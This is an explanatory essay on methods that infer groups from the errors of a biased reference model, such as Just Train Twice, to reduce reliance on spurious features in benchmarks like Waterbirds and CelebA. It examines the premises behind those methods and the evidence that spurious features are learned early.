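# Inferring groups from the errors of a biased reference model: what this treats as a spurious feature

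## Spurious features, groups, and the definition implied by a reference model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph of a bird to "waterbird" or "landbird". It learns from training examples, which are inputs paired with their recorded classes, called labels. Often more than one pattern in these examples predicts the label. Most photographs of ducks also show water, so a classifier can score well by recognising either the duck or the water. If it relies on the water, it will tend to fail on a duck in a field.

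A *core feature* is a property of the input that the people who define the task intend the classifier to use, such as the shape of the bird. A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but that they do not intend the classifier to use, such as the background. Both definitions depend on human intent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), likewise notes that tasks are "always defined by humans" and do not come with the data.

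So somebody has to notice the background and label it in every image, which takes a lot of work. Since about 2020, several methods have tried to do without those labels. They train a first model that is expected to rely on the spurious feature, and they treat the training examples it gets wrong as the ones where the feature is misleading. The spurious feature is then, by definition, whatever the first model happened to rely on. How well this replaces a person's judgement depends on a few premises, which are easiest to state for a specific dataset.

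### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training data, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

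The background is the spurious attribute here. A *group* consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, which gives four groups among the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues print the total and the smallest group. The other three counts come from *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on inferring groups, and they fit the 95% rule. (The same four numbers appear in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, but with the labels exchanged, so that the 56 images look like landbirds on water.)

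*Majority examples* are those in which the spurious correlation holds, here 4,555 images, and *minority examples* are the 240 in which it fails. Some papers call them bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. A classifier that used only the background would get 95.0% of the training images right but every minority example wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show that failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is zero for the background-only classifier.

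*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model $f$ that minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for input $x_i$ is from the label $y_i$. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the terms in this sum. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large general photograph collection. It classified every training image correctly, including the rare birds. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, so what it learned from the rare birds generalized poorly.

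### Group DRO

If the groups are known, one can train on them directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*, replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group (by more if the loss is high), rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high loss therefore have more influence on the updates.

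Group DRO does not help much by itself. A large network can drive the loss to nearly zero on every training example, which leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, group DRO and standard training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO did better when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from fitting every training example, for instance with a strong penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the penalty reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy, whereas standard training with the penalty fell to 21.3%.

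Under the penalty, the standard model classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly, even in the training data. A network that minimises average loss but cannot fit every example misclassifies the rare ones first. These errors are a problem for standard training, but they also help identify the rare examples, and the methods without group labels try to use that information.

### The other benchmarks

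Three more datasets appear beside Waterbirds in most of this work; *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) still uses the same four.

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious attribute because 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The 1,387 blond men are the smallest group.

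MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence has a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*). Of the pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions. The smallest of the six groups is the 1,521 pairs where the second sentence has a negation word and follows from the first.

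CivilComments has about 269,000 training comments from online forums, and the task is to classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as female, Black or Muslim. Among comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of those that do not.

Waterbirds is the simplest of the four datasets, and intuitions formed on it can mislead. A minority group is one where the correlation fails, and it need not be small. In CelebA, women without blond hair are a minority group, yet with 71,629 images they are the largest group. A classifier that saw only gender and made as few errors as possible would answer "not blond" for everybody, because most of the women, like most of the men, are not blond. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so the attribute can affect few predictions. MultiNLI is also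 the only one of the four whose classes are equally common. In the others, a classifier may do badly on a class simply because it is rare.

Two different datasets are called Colored MNIST, and results on one do not transfer to the other. Both start from MNIST, a standard dataset of greyscale handwritten digits.

- The ten-colour version comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. The classes are the ten digits, and each digit has its own colour. Between 95% and 99.5% of the 60,000 training images have the colour that belongs to their digit, and the rest have one of the other nine. The construction adds no wrong labels.
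- The two-class version comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but the construction then flips each label with probability 0.25. This is deliberate *label noise*: training examples whose recorded label is wrong. The images are red or green, and the colour follows the label after the flip.

According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the colour in the two-class version disagrees with the label in 20% of one half of the training data, 10% of the other half, and 90% of the test data. The two halves are *environments*, subsets of the data that differ in how a spurious feature relates to the label. Over both halves together, the colour predicts the label 85% of the time and the digit only 75%, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would have lower training accuracy than one that used only colour. In the ten-colour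 version, the digit always predicts the label and the colour nearly always does.

### What a reference model defines

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors of a first model in the plainest way. Take a training set, a network architecture and a training time $T$. Train a *reference model* $f_{\text{ref}}$ on the data with standard training, and stop at $T$. Then collect its *error set*, the training examples that it misclassifies:

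$$E=\{(x_i,y_i) : f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

The method uses $E$ as a proxy for the minority examples and everything outside $E$ as a proxy for the majority. It then trains a second model with extra weight on $E$.

This implies that the spurious feature is, by definition, *whatever property of the input the reference model relied on to make its predictions*. The method never names or looks for that property. It would proceed in the same way whether the reference model relied on the background, the colour blue, or some texture that occurs mostly in lakes, and the difference would show up only in $E$.

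Other methods apply the same idea differently. Nam and colleagues make the reference model biased on purpose, and *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses the reference model to split the training data into environments.

Group DRO instead starts with a person who already suspects a particular attribute, such as the background. Anyone can check that attribute by looking at whether an image shows land or water. The method can also tolerate some error in the choice of attributes. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% for standard training. But a person cannot name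 an attribute that nobody has noticed, so the reference model has an advantage in that case.

This implicit definition no longer depends on which features people intended the model to use. If the reference model had learned the shape of the bird, shape would count as the spurious feature and oddly shaped birds would be the minority. Nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. Just Train Twice does rely on human judgment at one point, because Liu and colleagues choose $T$ with a small validation set that has group labels, and someone had to identify the background as the spurious feature to make those labels.

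The implicit definition is also relative to three choices that the ordinary definition ignores.

**Training time.** After one pass through Waterbirds, the standard model of Sagawa and colleagues had 7.1% accuracy on its worst group of training images. After 300 passes it had 100%, and a reference model with that accuracy makes no training errors, so its error set is empty. Liu and colleagues found that the second model did well on the worst group when the reference model was trained for $T$ = 40 to 60 passes, and worse when $T$ was lower or higher.

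Which feature counts as spurious under this definition depends on the dataset. If half the landbirds and half the waterbirds stood on water, the background would not predict the type of bird. The same network, trained for the same number of passes, would then make its errors for some other reason, and a different feature would count as spurious.

Sagawa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Idrissi and colleagues all applied standard training to a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on the same photograph collection. Their worst-group accuracies were 60.0%, 72.6% and 85.5%, respectively. The three teams searched over different settings and chose among them differently, which was enough to change the worst-group accuracy. Changing the architecture would probably matter at least as much.

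The spurious feature in Waterbirds is fixed when a person names it as the background, but under the definition implied by a reference model, it depends on which network is the reference and how long it was trained.

### Three premises

For the implicit definition to agree with the ordinary one, three things have to be true:

1. The reference model relies on the spurious feature.
2. It relies on little else.
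3. Its errors occur because that feature misleads it, and not for another reason.

The later sections test these in turn. Each can fail while the procedure runs without complaint, as some invented variations on Waterbirds make clear.

If every waterbird in the data were a pelican and every landbird a wren, with the backgrounds as before, the network might well learn to recognize the pelican's conspicuous bill before it learned anything about lakes. The reference model would then not rely on the background, and it would classify pelicans on land correctly. Its errors would be pictures in which the bird has turned its head away, on any background. A group's *enrichment* is its share of the error set $E$ divided by its share of the training data. For waterbirds on land it would be about 1, meaning that $E$ contains no more of them than a random sample of the same size would. The second model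 would get extra training on pictures with hidden bills and would learn nothing new about backgrounds.

Suppose that the reference model uses the background but has also learned to recognize webbed feet. Of the 56 waterbirds on land, say 40 show their feet. The model classifies those 40 correctly, so only 16 enter $E$. The method groups the other 40 with the majority, even though their backgrounds are misleading. Nam and colleagues bias the reference model on purpose to avoid this failure, because they saw that ordinary training on ten-colour Colored MNIST also taught the model part of the digit. The formal result of Creager and colleagues assumes a reference model that uses only the spurious feature, and they offer no guarantee for one that uses a mixture of features.

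Finally, suppose the reference model relies only on the background, and an annotator mislabels 200 of the landbirds on land as waterbirds. The model correctly predicts "landbird" for all 200, but its predictions disagree with the labels, so all 200 go into $E$ even though the background did not mislead the model about any of them. Groups depend on the recorded label, so these images count as waterbirds on land, along with the 56 real ones. The enrichment of that group looks excellent, but 200 of the 256 "waterbirds on land" that the second model trains on are landbirds.

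## What "easier to learn" means and the evidence that spurious features are learned first

Premise 1 is that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. The usual argument for this is that neural networks learn spurious features before core features, so a network stopped early has learned the background but not yet the bird. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Nam and colleagues swapped which feature was spurious and which was core.

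### Swapping the target and the bias

In ten-colour Colored MNIST, either the digit or the colour can serve as the label. Nam and colleagues trained one small network to name the digit, on data where 99% of the images had the colour assigned to their digit, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the correlated property. They tested both networks on balanced images, in which every digit appears equally often in every colour, and compared them with networks trained on data without the correlation.

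Nam and colleagues did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and damaged each photograph in one of ten ways, pairing each kind of damage with one kind of object. One version uses weather effects and distortions such as fog, frost and pixelation, and the other mostly uses noise and blur.

| Dataset | Network must name | Correlated property | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
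|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (weather, distortion) | object | corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (weather, distortion) | corruption | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (noise, blur) | object | corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (noise, blur) | corruption | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

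Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if a model trained on the biased data does worse on balanced data than a model trained without the bias, and *benign* if it does not. Colour is a malignant bias for a network trained to name digits, but the digit is a benign bias for a network trained to name colours. The correlation is equally strong in both tasks, so its strength can't explain the difference. They argue that colour is easier to learn than shape, and that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target.

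After 100 passes through the data, the digit network had learned a fair amount about digits as well as colour. It scored 50.34% on the balanced images, where a classifier that used only colour would score 10%, because a tenth of those images have the colour that belongs to their digit. The network got 44.83% of the other images right. The corresponding figure on the weather version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 is only 14.24%.

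The explanation is somewhat circular, because Nam and colleagues conclude that colour is easier from the harm it does to the digit network, then use "easier" to explain that harm. A more independent test would change how easy the bias is and see whether the harm changes. They tried this in an appendix, with mixed results. On Colored MNIST, they changed the amount of random variation in each colour over a tenfold range, and accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%. Perhaps the colours remained easy to tell apart even at the noisy end. On the weather version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 35.4% to 22.7% over four levels of severity. But heavier corruption also makes the object harder to see, and the two effects can't be separated without the unbiased accuracy at each level.

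### The order in which a network fits the examples

The swap experiment compares fully trained networks, but a reference model is often only partly trained, so Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. When the bias is malignant, the loss on majority examples drops quickly to almost zero. The loss on minority examples rises at first and begins to fall only once the majority loss is close to zero. While the minority loss rises, the network assigns less probability to the correct digit, presumably because it assigns more to the digit that goes with the colour.

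A reference model whose training stops during this period should misclassify most minority examples and few majority examples, as Just Train Twice requires. When the bias is benign, the two loss curves almost coincide. The error set should then contain minority examples in roughly the same proportion as the training set, an enrichment of about 1.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports a similar order on Waterbirds. Every few passes through the training data, Fazla and Hashemi showed a ResNet-50 the training pictures of landbirds on land as whole pictures, as the bird alone, and as the background alone. The network's average output for the background alone settled much sooner than it did for the bird alone. This is more direct evidence than accuracy because it separates the response to each part of the picture. However,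 it covers only one majority group, and a bird without a background is an unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the delay.

### Four meanings of "easy"

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, note that the literature has no canonical definition of an easy or a difficult feature. At least four meanings are in use:

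- The network learns the feature in fewer steps. Loss curves measure this, and it is the meaning that matters for a reference model with a stopping time $T$. It is also the hardest to know in advance, since finding out requires training a network.
- A simple rule is enough to use the feature. Telling red from green takes one threshold, whereas telling a 3 from an 8 means combining many pixels. Barsbey and colleagues use a dataset in which both features are strings of bits and the question is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The spurious string is shorter than the core string.
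- The feature has little noise, so that its value is easy to read off the input. Nam and colleagues changed this when they varied the random variation in each colour.
- The feature is salient, meaning that it is large or bright or otherwise makes up much of the input. In Double MNIST, which Barsbey and colleagues designed, each image shows two digits. The left digit is the core feature and the brighter right digit is the spurious one. Reading either digit takes the same kind of rule, so the main difference is brightness.

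Barsbey and colleagues suggest comparing how difficult it is to estimate the label from the core feature with how difficult it is to estimate the spurious attribute from the spurious feature. This comparison covers both the complexity of the rule and the noise, but it doesn't specify the learner. They also report that networks trained with a large *learning rate* (the size of each update to the weights) rely less on spurious features, across many datasets and architectures. On the same Double MNIST images, networks with a high learning rate tended to respond to the dim core digit, unlike networks with a low one. So how easy a feature is to learn depends on the learner as well as the data, although these results mostly concern how well the trained networks do. A network with a high learning rate could still learn the bright digit first and stop relying on it later.

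### Earlier work on simplicity bias

Most of the ideas behind these definitions predate 2025. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. These networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which updates the weights on one small random batch of examples at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues argued in 2019 that SGD learns functions of increasing complexity. In 2020, Shah and colleagues described the pitfalls of simplicity bias, including networks that depend on the simplest feature and ignore others that are just as informative. In earlier work on label noise, Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks fit the common patterns in correctly labelled examples before they fit randomly labelled ones. Nam and colleagues cite this as a parallel to their own loss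 curves.

The word "simple" tends to conflate two properties of a feature that Hermann and colleagues distinguished in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024). *Predictiveness* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In Waterbirds the background is less predictive than the bird but probably more available. A network that selected features only by predictiveness would use the bird.

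Also in 2024, Yang and colleagues proved that SGD learns spurious features early, for a linearised version of the network with squared-error loss. In experiments on Boolean features that year, Qiu and colleagues found that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. Two papers from June 2026 offer proofs in other settings.

### A model in which strength and speed disagree

Fazla and Hashemi give each example a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$. In the majority of examples, a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, $a$ equals $y$. The network is the sum of two smaller networks that share no weights. One takes only the core part of the input, such as the bird, and the other takes only the spurious part.

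The analysis uses the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealisation of very wide networks in which a fixed function, the kernel, determines how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The data follow a *spiked covariance* model, in which a few directions carry a strong signal and the rest are noise. In the simplest version, each part of the network has a kernel with a single strength. Training on one waterbird moves the core part's output on every other waterbird by an amount proportional to $\beta^c$, and moves its output on every landbird equally far in the opposite direction. The spurious part does the same for backgrounds, with strength $\beta^s$.

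At the start of training, the network's output averages zero over the random initial weights, and every example pushes equally hard towards its own label. In the core part all of these pushes agree, because examples with the same label have the same core feature. In the spurious part the majority pushes one way and the minority pushes back, which leaves a net share of $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$. An example's *margin* is the network's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the network is right. The expected margins therefore begin to change at these rates:

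$$\text{majority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta^c+\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right]\qquad\text{minority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta^c-\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right]$$

If $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, the minority examples' margin becomes negative. For some time after training starts, the expected output is then right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. The errors of that output would be exactly the minority examples, so all three premises would hold.

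However, the theorem assumes this inequality. Fazla and Hashemi call it the simplicity bias condition and treat both strengths as unknown. They prove that the network learns the spurious feature faster if that feature has a large enough advantage, but whether lakes and forests have that advantage over birds is an empirical question.

In this model, a feature can also be easier in the sense of being stronger, yet be learned more slowly. Suppose that $\beta^s=1.5$, $\beta^c=1$ and 75% of the examples are majority examples. The network then learns the spurious part at a rate of $1.5\times0.5/2=0.375$ and the core part at $0.5$. The minority margin grows at $0.125$, so on average neither group is misclassified and the error set is empty. With the same feature strengths but 95% majority examples, as in Waterbirds, the spurious rate rises to $0.675$ and the minority margin falls at $0.175$. The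 network learns the spurious part faster than the core part when more than five sixths of the examples are majority examples.

The model is much simpler than a real network. Its two parts can't interfere with each other, whereas a ResNet processes bird and background through the same layers. Its kernel is fixed, so it never learns new internal features. In the simplest version every bird is equally recognisable, though an appendix relaxes this. The result covers only an initial interval of unspecified length, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Fazla and Hashemi infer that the spurious feature will dominate the loss throughout training, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

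### A linear shortcut in the XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop the fixed kernel and follow how the network's weights change. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two values differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone gives any information about the label, so the network must combine them. The third value, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, which are the minority. Each remaining value is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

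Here "easy" means that a simple rule is enough. A linear rule can use $x_3$, while the core feature requires a product of two values. The network has one hidden layer, and both layers of weights are trained together on fresh examples at every step.

The proof divides training into phases. In a very short opening phase, every hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so every unit moves the prediction toward $x_3$. The weights on $x_3$ then grow by a roughly constant percentage at each step. The weights in the direction of the XOR signal can also grow in proportion to their size, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 100 with ten thousand input values, ignoring logarithmic factors. Soon the network's prediction on almost every input is $x_3$.

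The last phase takes up most of the training. The network now classifies majority examples correctly by a wide margin, so their gradients are small and the $x_3$ weights grow more slowly. The growth of the XOR weights slows much more, because the large $x_3$ weights suppress it exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar train the network on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if $x_3$ were uninformative. Even so, as $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority.

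The proof for this last phase requires the minority share to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows, but Waterbirds has a fixed share of 5%. The proof for the opening phases still works with a fixed share, so it supports the claim that the network learns the spurious feature first. It doesn't show that the network never learns the core feature.

In fact the simulations suggest that it often does. With inputs of length 100 and a large enough minority share, the weights on $x_3$ grow and then shrink, and some hidden units pick up the XOR signal at around step 500. The network ends up with some units for $x_3$ and other units for XOR, and it never fully forgets $x_3$. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

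$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

until it overtakes the spurious one. The rate is about 0.28 for a minority share of 5% and 0.09 for a share of 1%, so in the second case the core feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up.

This affects when to stop training a reference model. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice should not collect its errors until the opening phases are over, because before then the errors may have little to do with the minority. If the minority share is fixed, the errors should also stop being useful at some point, because the network eventually learns the core feature. That would fit the intermediate stopping times that Liu and colleagues found best on Waterbirds, but the theory can't predict those times because it covers only networks with one hidden layer, inputs made of $\pm1$ values, correct labels, and exactly one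 core and one spurious feature.

### Why the converse does not follow

In both 2026 models, the spurious feature's advantage is an assumption. Fazla and Hashemi assume an inequality between strengths, and LaBonte and Muthukumar choose a linear spurious feature and a quadratic core feature. Neither proof uses the fact that nobody intended the classifier to use the spurious feature, and it's hard to see how one could. If $x_3$ were the label and $-x_1x_2$ merely tended to agree with it, the network would presumably still learn $x_3$ first, although $x_3$ would then be the correct feature to learn.

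So there are two claims to keep apart:

- **Claim A:** if a spurious feature harms a standard model, the network learned that feature early.
- **Claim B:** if a network learned a feature early, that feature is spurious.

The experiments and proofs above support claim A, at least for the datasets and models they cover. But a method that treats the errors of an early-stopped model as the minority group depends on something closer to claim B.

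The swap experiment contains a counterexample to claim B. The network trained to name colours reached 99.97% accuracy, so it learned colour, which was the feature the task intended. Its training images look almost the same as those in the digit task, since 99% of the images in both tasks show a digit in the colour paired with that digit. Stopping that network early would give a reference model that relies on the core feature.

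Recognising the benign case from the loss curves requires group labels, because one has to check that the majority and minority curves coincide. Without labels, one sees only a single collection of losses, some higher than others. A briefly trained network would produce such a collection on ordinary MNIST too, where the digits have no colour and its mistakes are presumably on badly written ones.

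The evidence for claim A also has a selection effect. Researchers use Waterbirds and the biased versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 because standard training does badly on them, which makes their bias malignant by Nam and colleagues' definition. These experiments can therefore show when networks learn harmful biases. But claim B depends on how often a harmful bias is the first thing a network learns in datasets that weren't chosen for this reason, which these experiments can't show.

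Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Learning from Failure, which amplifies whatever a network learns early, still needs human knowledge about whether the bias in a dataset behaves as their observations describe. They call this a yes/no type of knowledge, and for the colour-naming task the correct answer is "no". Supplying that answer certainly takes less work than labelling the background of every image.

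## Just Train Twice: the errors of a briefly trained model as a group

If the mistakes of a briefly trained model pick out the minority examples, the error sets of Just Train Twice should show it.

### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues add two settings to standard training: the number $T$ of passes through the data used to train the reference model, and a weight $\lambda$.

1. Train the reference model for $T$ passes and collect its error set $E$.
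2. Build a new training set that contains each example of $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
3. Train a second model on the new set, again with standard training.

The second model therefore minimises, up to a constant factor,

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y)$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary standard training. The two models share an architecture, and $E$ stays fixed while the second one trains. On Waterbirds the search over settings arrived at $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$, so each misclassified bird counts as much as a hundred others. On CelebA the values were 1 and 50, and on both text datasets they were 2 and 6. (A pass means very different amounts of training. Sixty passes through Waterbirds come to about 4,500 weight updates, and one pass through CelebA to about 1,300.)

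The good range for $T$ on Waterbirds is 40 to 60 passes. A reference model that stops too early has not yet learned to rely on the background, and one that trains for too long learns to recognise the birds or memorises the rare pictures, so $E$ shrinks and the second stage comes closer to standard training.

Besides being stopped early, the reference model on Waterbirds is trained with the same very small learning rate and very strong penalty on large weights as the second model. Sagawa and colleagues had already seen that such a penalty makes a standard model fail on rare training examples. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which presents a later method for the same problem, describes Just Train Twice as tuning its settings to induce bias. That description of the procedure seems right to me, because someone adjusts the reference model, using group labels on a validation set, until its errors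 are useful.

### What it gains and what it costs

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets, in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

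Liu and colleagues took the first three group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues, who used an extra adjustment that favours small groups. The Waterbirds result here is therefore 91.4%, rather than the 84.6% that group DRO reached with the weight penalty alone.

Just Train Twice improved worst-group accuracy on every dataset, by 16.2 points on average, and closed about 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. That share, calculated from the table, is 95% on CivilComments and 48% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by a mean of 4.2 points across the datasets. The largest loss was on CelebA, where Just Train Twice lost 7.6 points and group DRO lost only 2.7.

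### Inside the Waterbirds error set

Standard training does worst on waterbirds on land, which account for 56 training images. Liu and colleagues report that $E$ contains 87.5% of them (its *recall*), or 49 images. Waterbirds on land make up 19.1% of $E$ (its *precision*), compared with 1.2% of the training data. So $E$ must contain roughly 260 images ($49/0.191 \approx 257$).

The other four-fifths are more surprising. Liu and colleagues report the enrichment of each group, and multiplying a group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives its share of $E$. The last three columns below are calculated this way and are not published figures.

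| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Share of $E$ | Images in $E$ | Part of the group in $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 70 | 38% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 138 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | 4 | 0.1% |

The reference model clearly uses the background. It misclassifies 88% of the waterbirds on land but only 13% of those on water, and the contrast among landbirds is sharper still. Premise 1 holds here. However, $E$ is a poor list of minority examples. More than half of it is waterbirds on water, where the correlation holds, and it omits about half of the 240 minority images, mostly landbirds on water that the model classified correctly.

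Part of the trouble is just that the majority is so much larger. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive the minority share of an error set for a reference model that follows the spurious attribute except on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples. If $\rho$ is the majority's share of the data, the minority's share of the errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

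For $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ the formula gives about 72%, so a model that departs from the background on only one image in fifty makes more than a quarter of its errors on the majority. In the real error set, the share is only about 46%. The formula also assumes the same $\epsilon$ for every group, but the actual model departed from the background on 0.1% of the landbirds on land and on 62% of the landbirds on water.

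### Rare classes cause errors too

Liu and colleagues suggest that the waterbirds on water are in $E$ because of label imbalance. Only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, so a model that is unsure does best by answering "landbird", and its errors are then mostly waterbirds, whatever the background. By the counts above, waterbirds make up about 72% of $E$. The same tendency to answer "landbird" would explain why so many landbirds on water are absent from $E$. The model could classify them correctly, despite the misleading background, without having learned anything about the shape of birds.

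Another possible explanation is the large amount of land in some of the water backgrounds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows a waterbird in front of such a background. A model that relied on the background could be misled by that picture even though its group label is "water", in which case premise 3 would hold after all. Balancing the classes before training the reference model would help separate the two explanations, since errors caused by imbalance should mostly disappear.

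Liu and colleagues tested whether these images are useful by removing all the waterbirds on water from $E$. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. This doesn't show why the reference model misclassified the images, but it does show that the method needs them. Counting the repeated images suggests why it needs them. The next table gives the percentage of waterbirds among the images with each background, calculated from the approximate counts and assuming that $\lambda$ stays at 100.

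| Training data for the second model | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1.6% | 85% |
| With $E$ repeated | 56% | 67% |
| With $E$ repeated, minus waterbirds on water | 56% | 13% |

Repeating the full error set leaves the background only weakly correlated with the label. Without the waterbirds on water, water becomes strong evidence for a *landbird*, reversing the original correlation. A different $\lambda$ might have softened this. In a similar pair of removals in an appendix, dropping either all the majority examples or all the minority examples from $E$ hurt worst-group performance considerably on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Liu and colleagues caution that they kept the settings tuned for the full error set in those experiments.

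On CelebA the imbalance is more visible. By the same arithmetic, $E$ holds about 14,000 faces, and roughly three quarters of them are blond women, for whom the correlation between gender and hair colour holds. The enrichment is 10.44 for blond men and 5.42 for blond women. Gender plainly matters, since after one pass the reference model misses 95% of the blond men and about 47% of the blond women, but a model that misses nearly half of the blond women is mostly reluctant to answer "blond" at all. Repeating $E$ 50 times raises the share of blond people from 15% to around 70%, which probably accounts for much of the 7.6-point loss in average accuracy. (For the two non-blond groups the printed enrichments are 0.32 for men and 0.01 for women. That is odd, because standard training does better on the men, and the two rows may be exchanged.)

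In CivilComments, all eight groups of toxic comments that mention an identity have nearly the same enrichment, between 8.48 and 8.58, and no group of non-toxic comments exceeds 0.09. Toxic comments are 11.3% of the data, so a model that called every comment non-toxic would produce an enrichment of 8.8 for each toxic group. $E$ is also about the size of the toxic class, with about 30,400 comments compared with 30,515 toxic ones in the training data. The error set is therefore very nearly the toxic class, and it carries almost no information about identities, the supposed spurious feature. Repeating it six times brings toxic comments to a little over 40% of the data. Just Train Twice in effect balances the classes here, and Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset.

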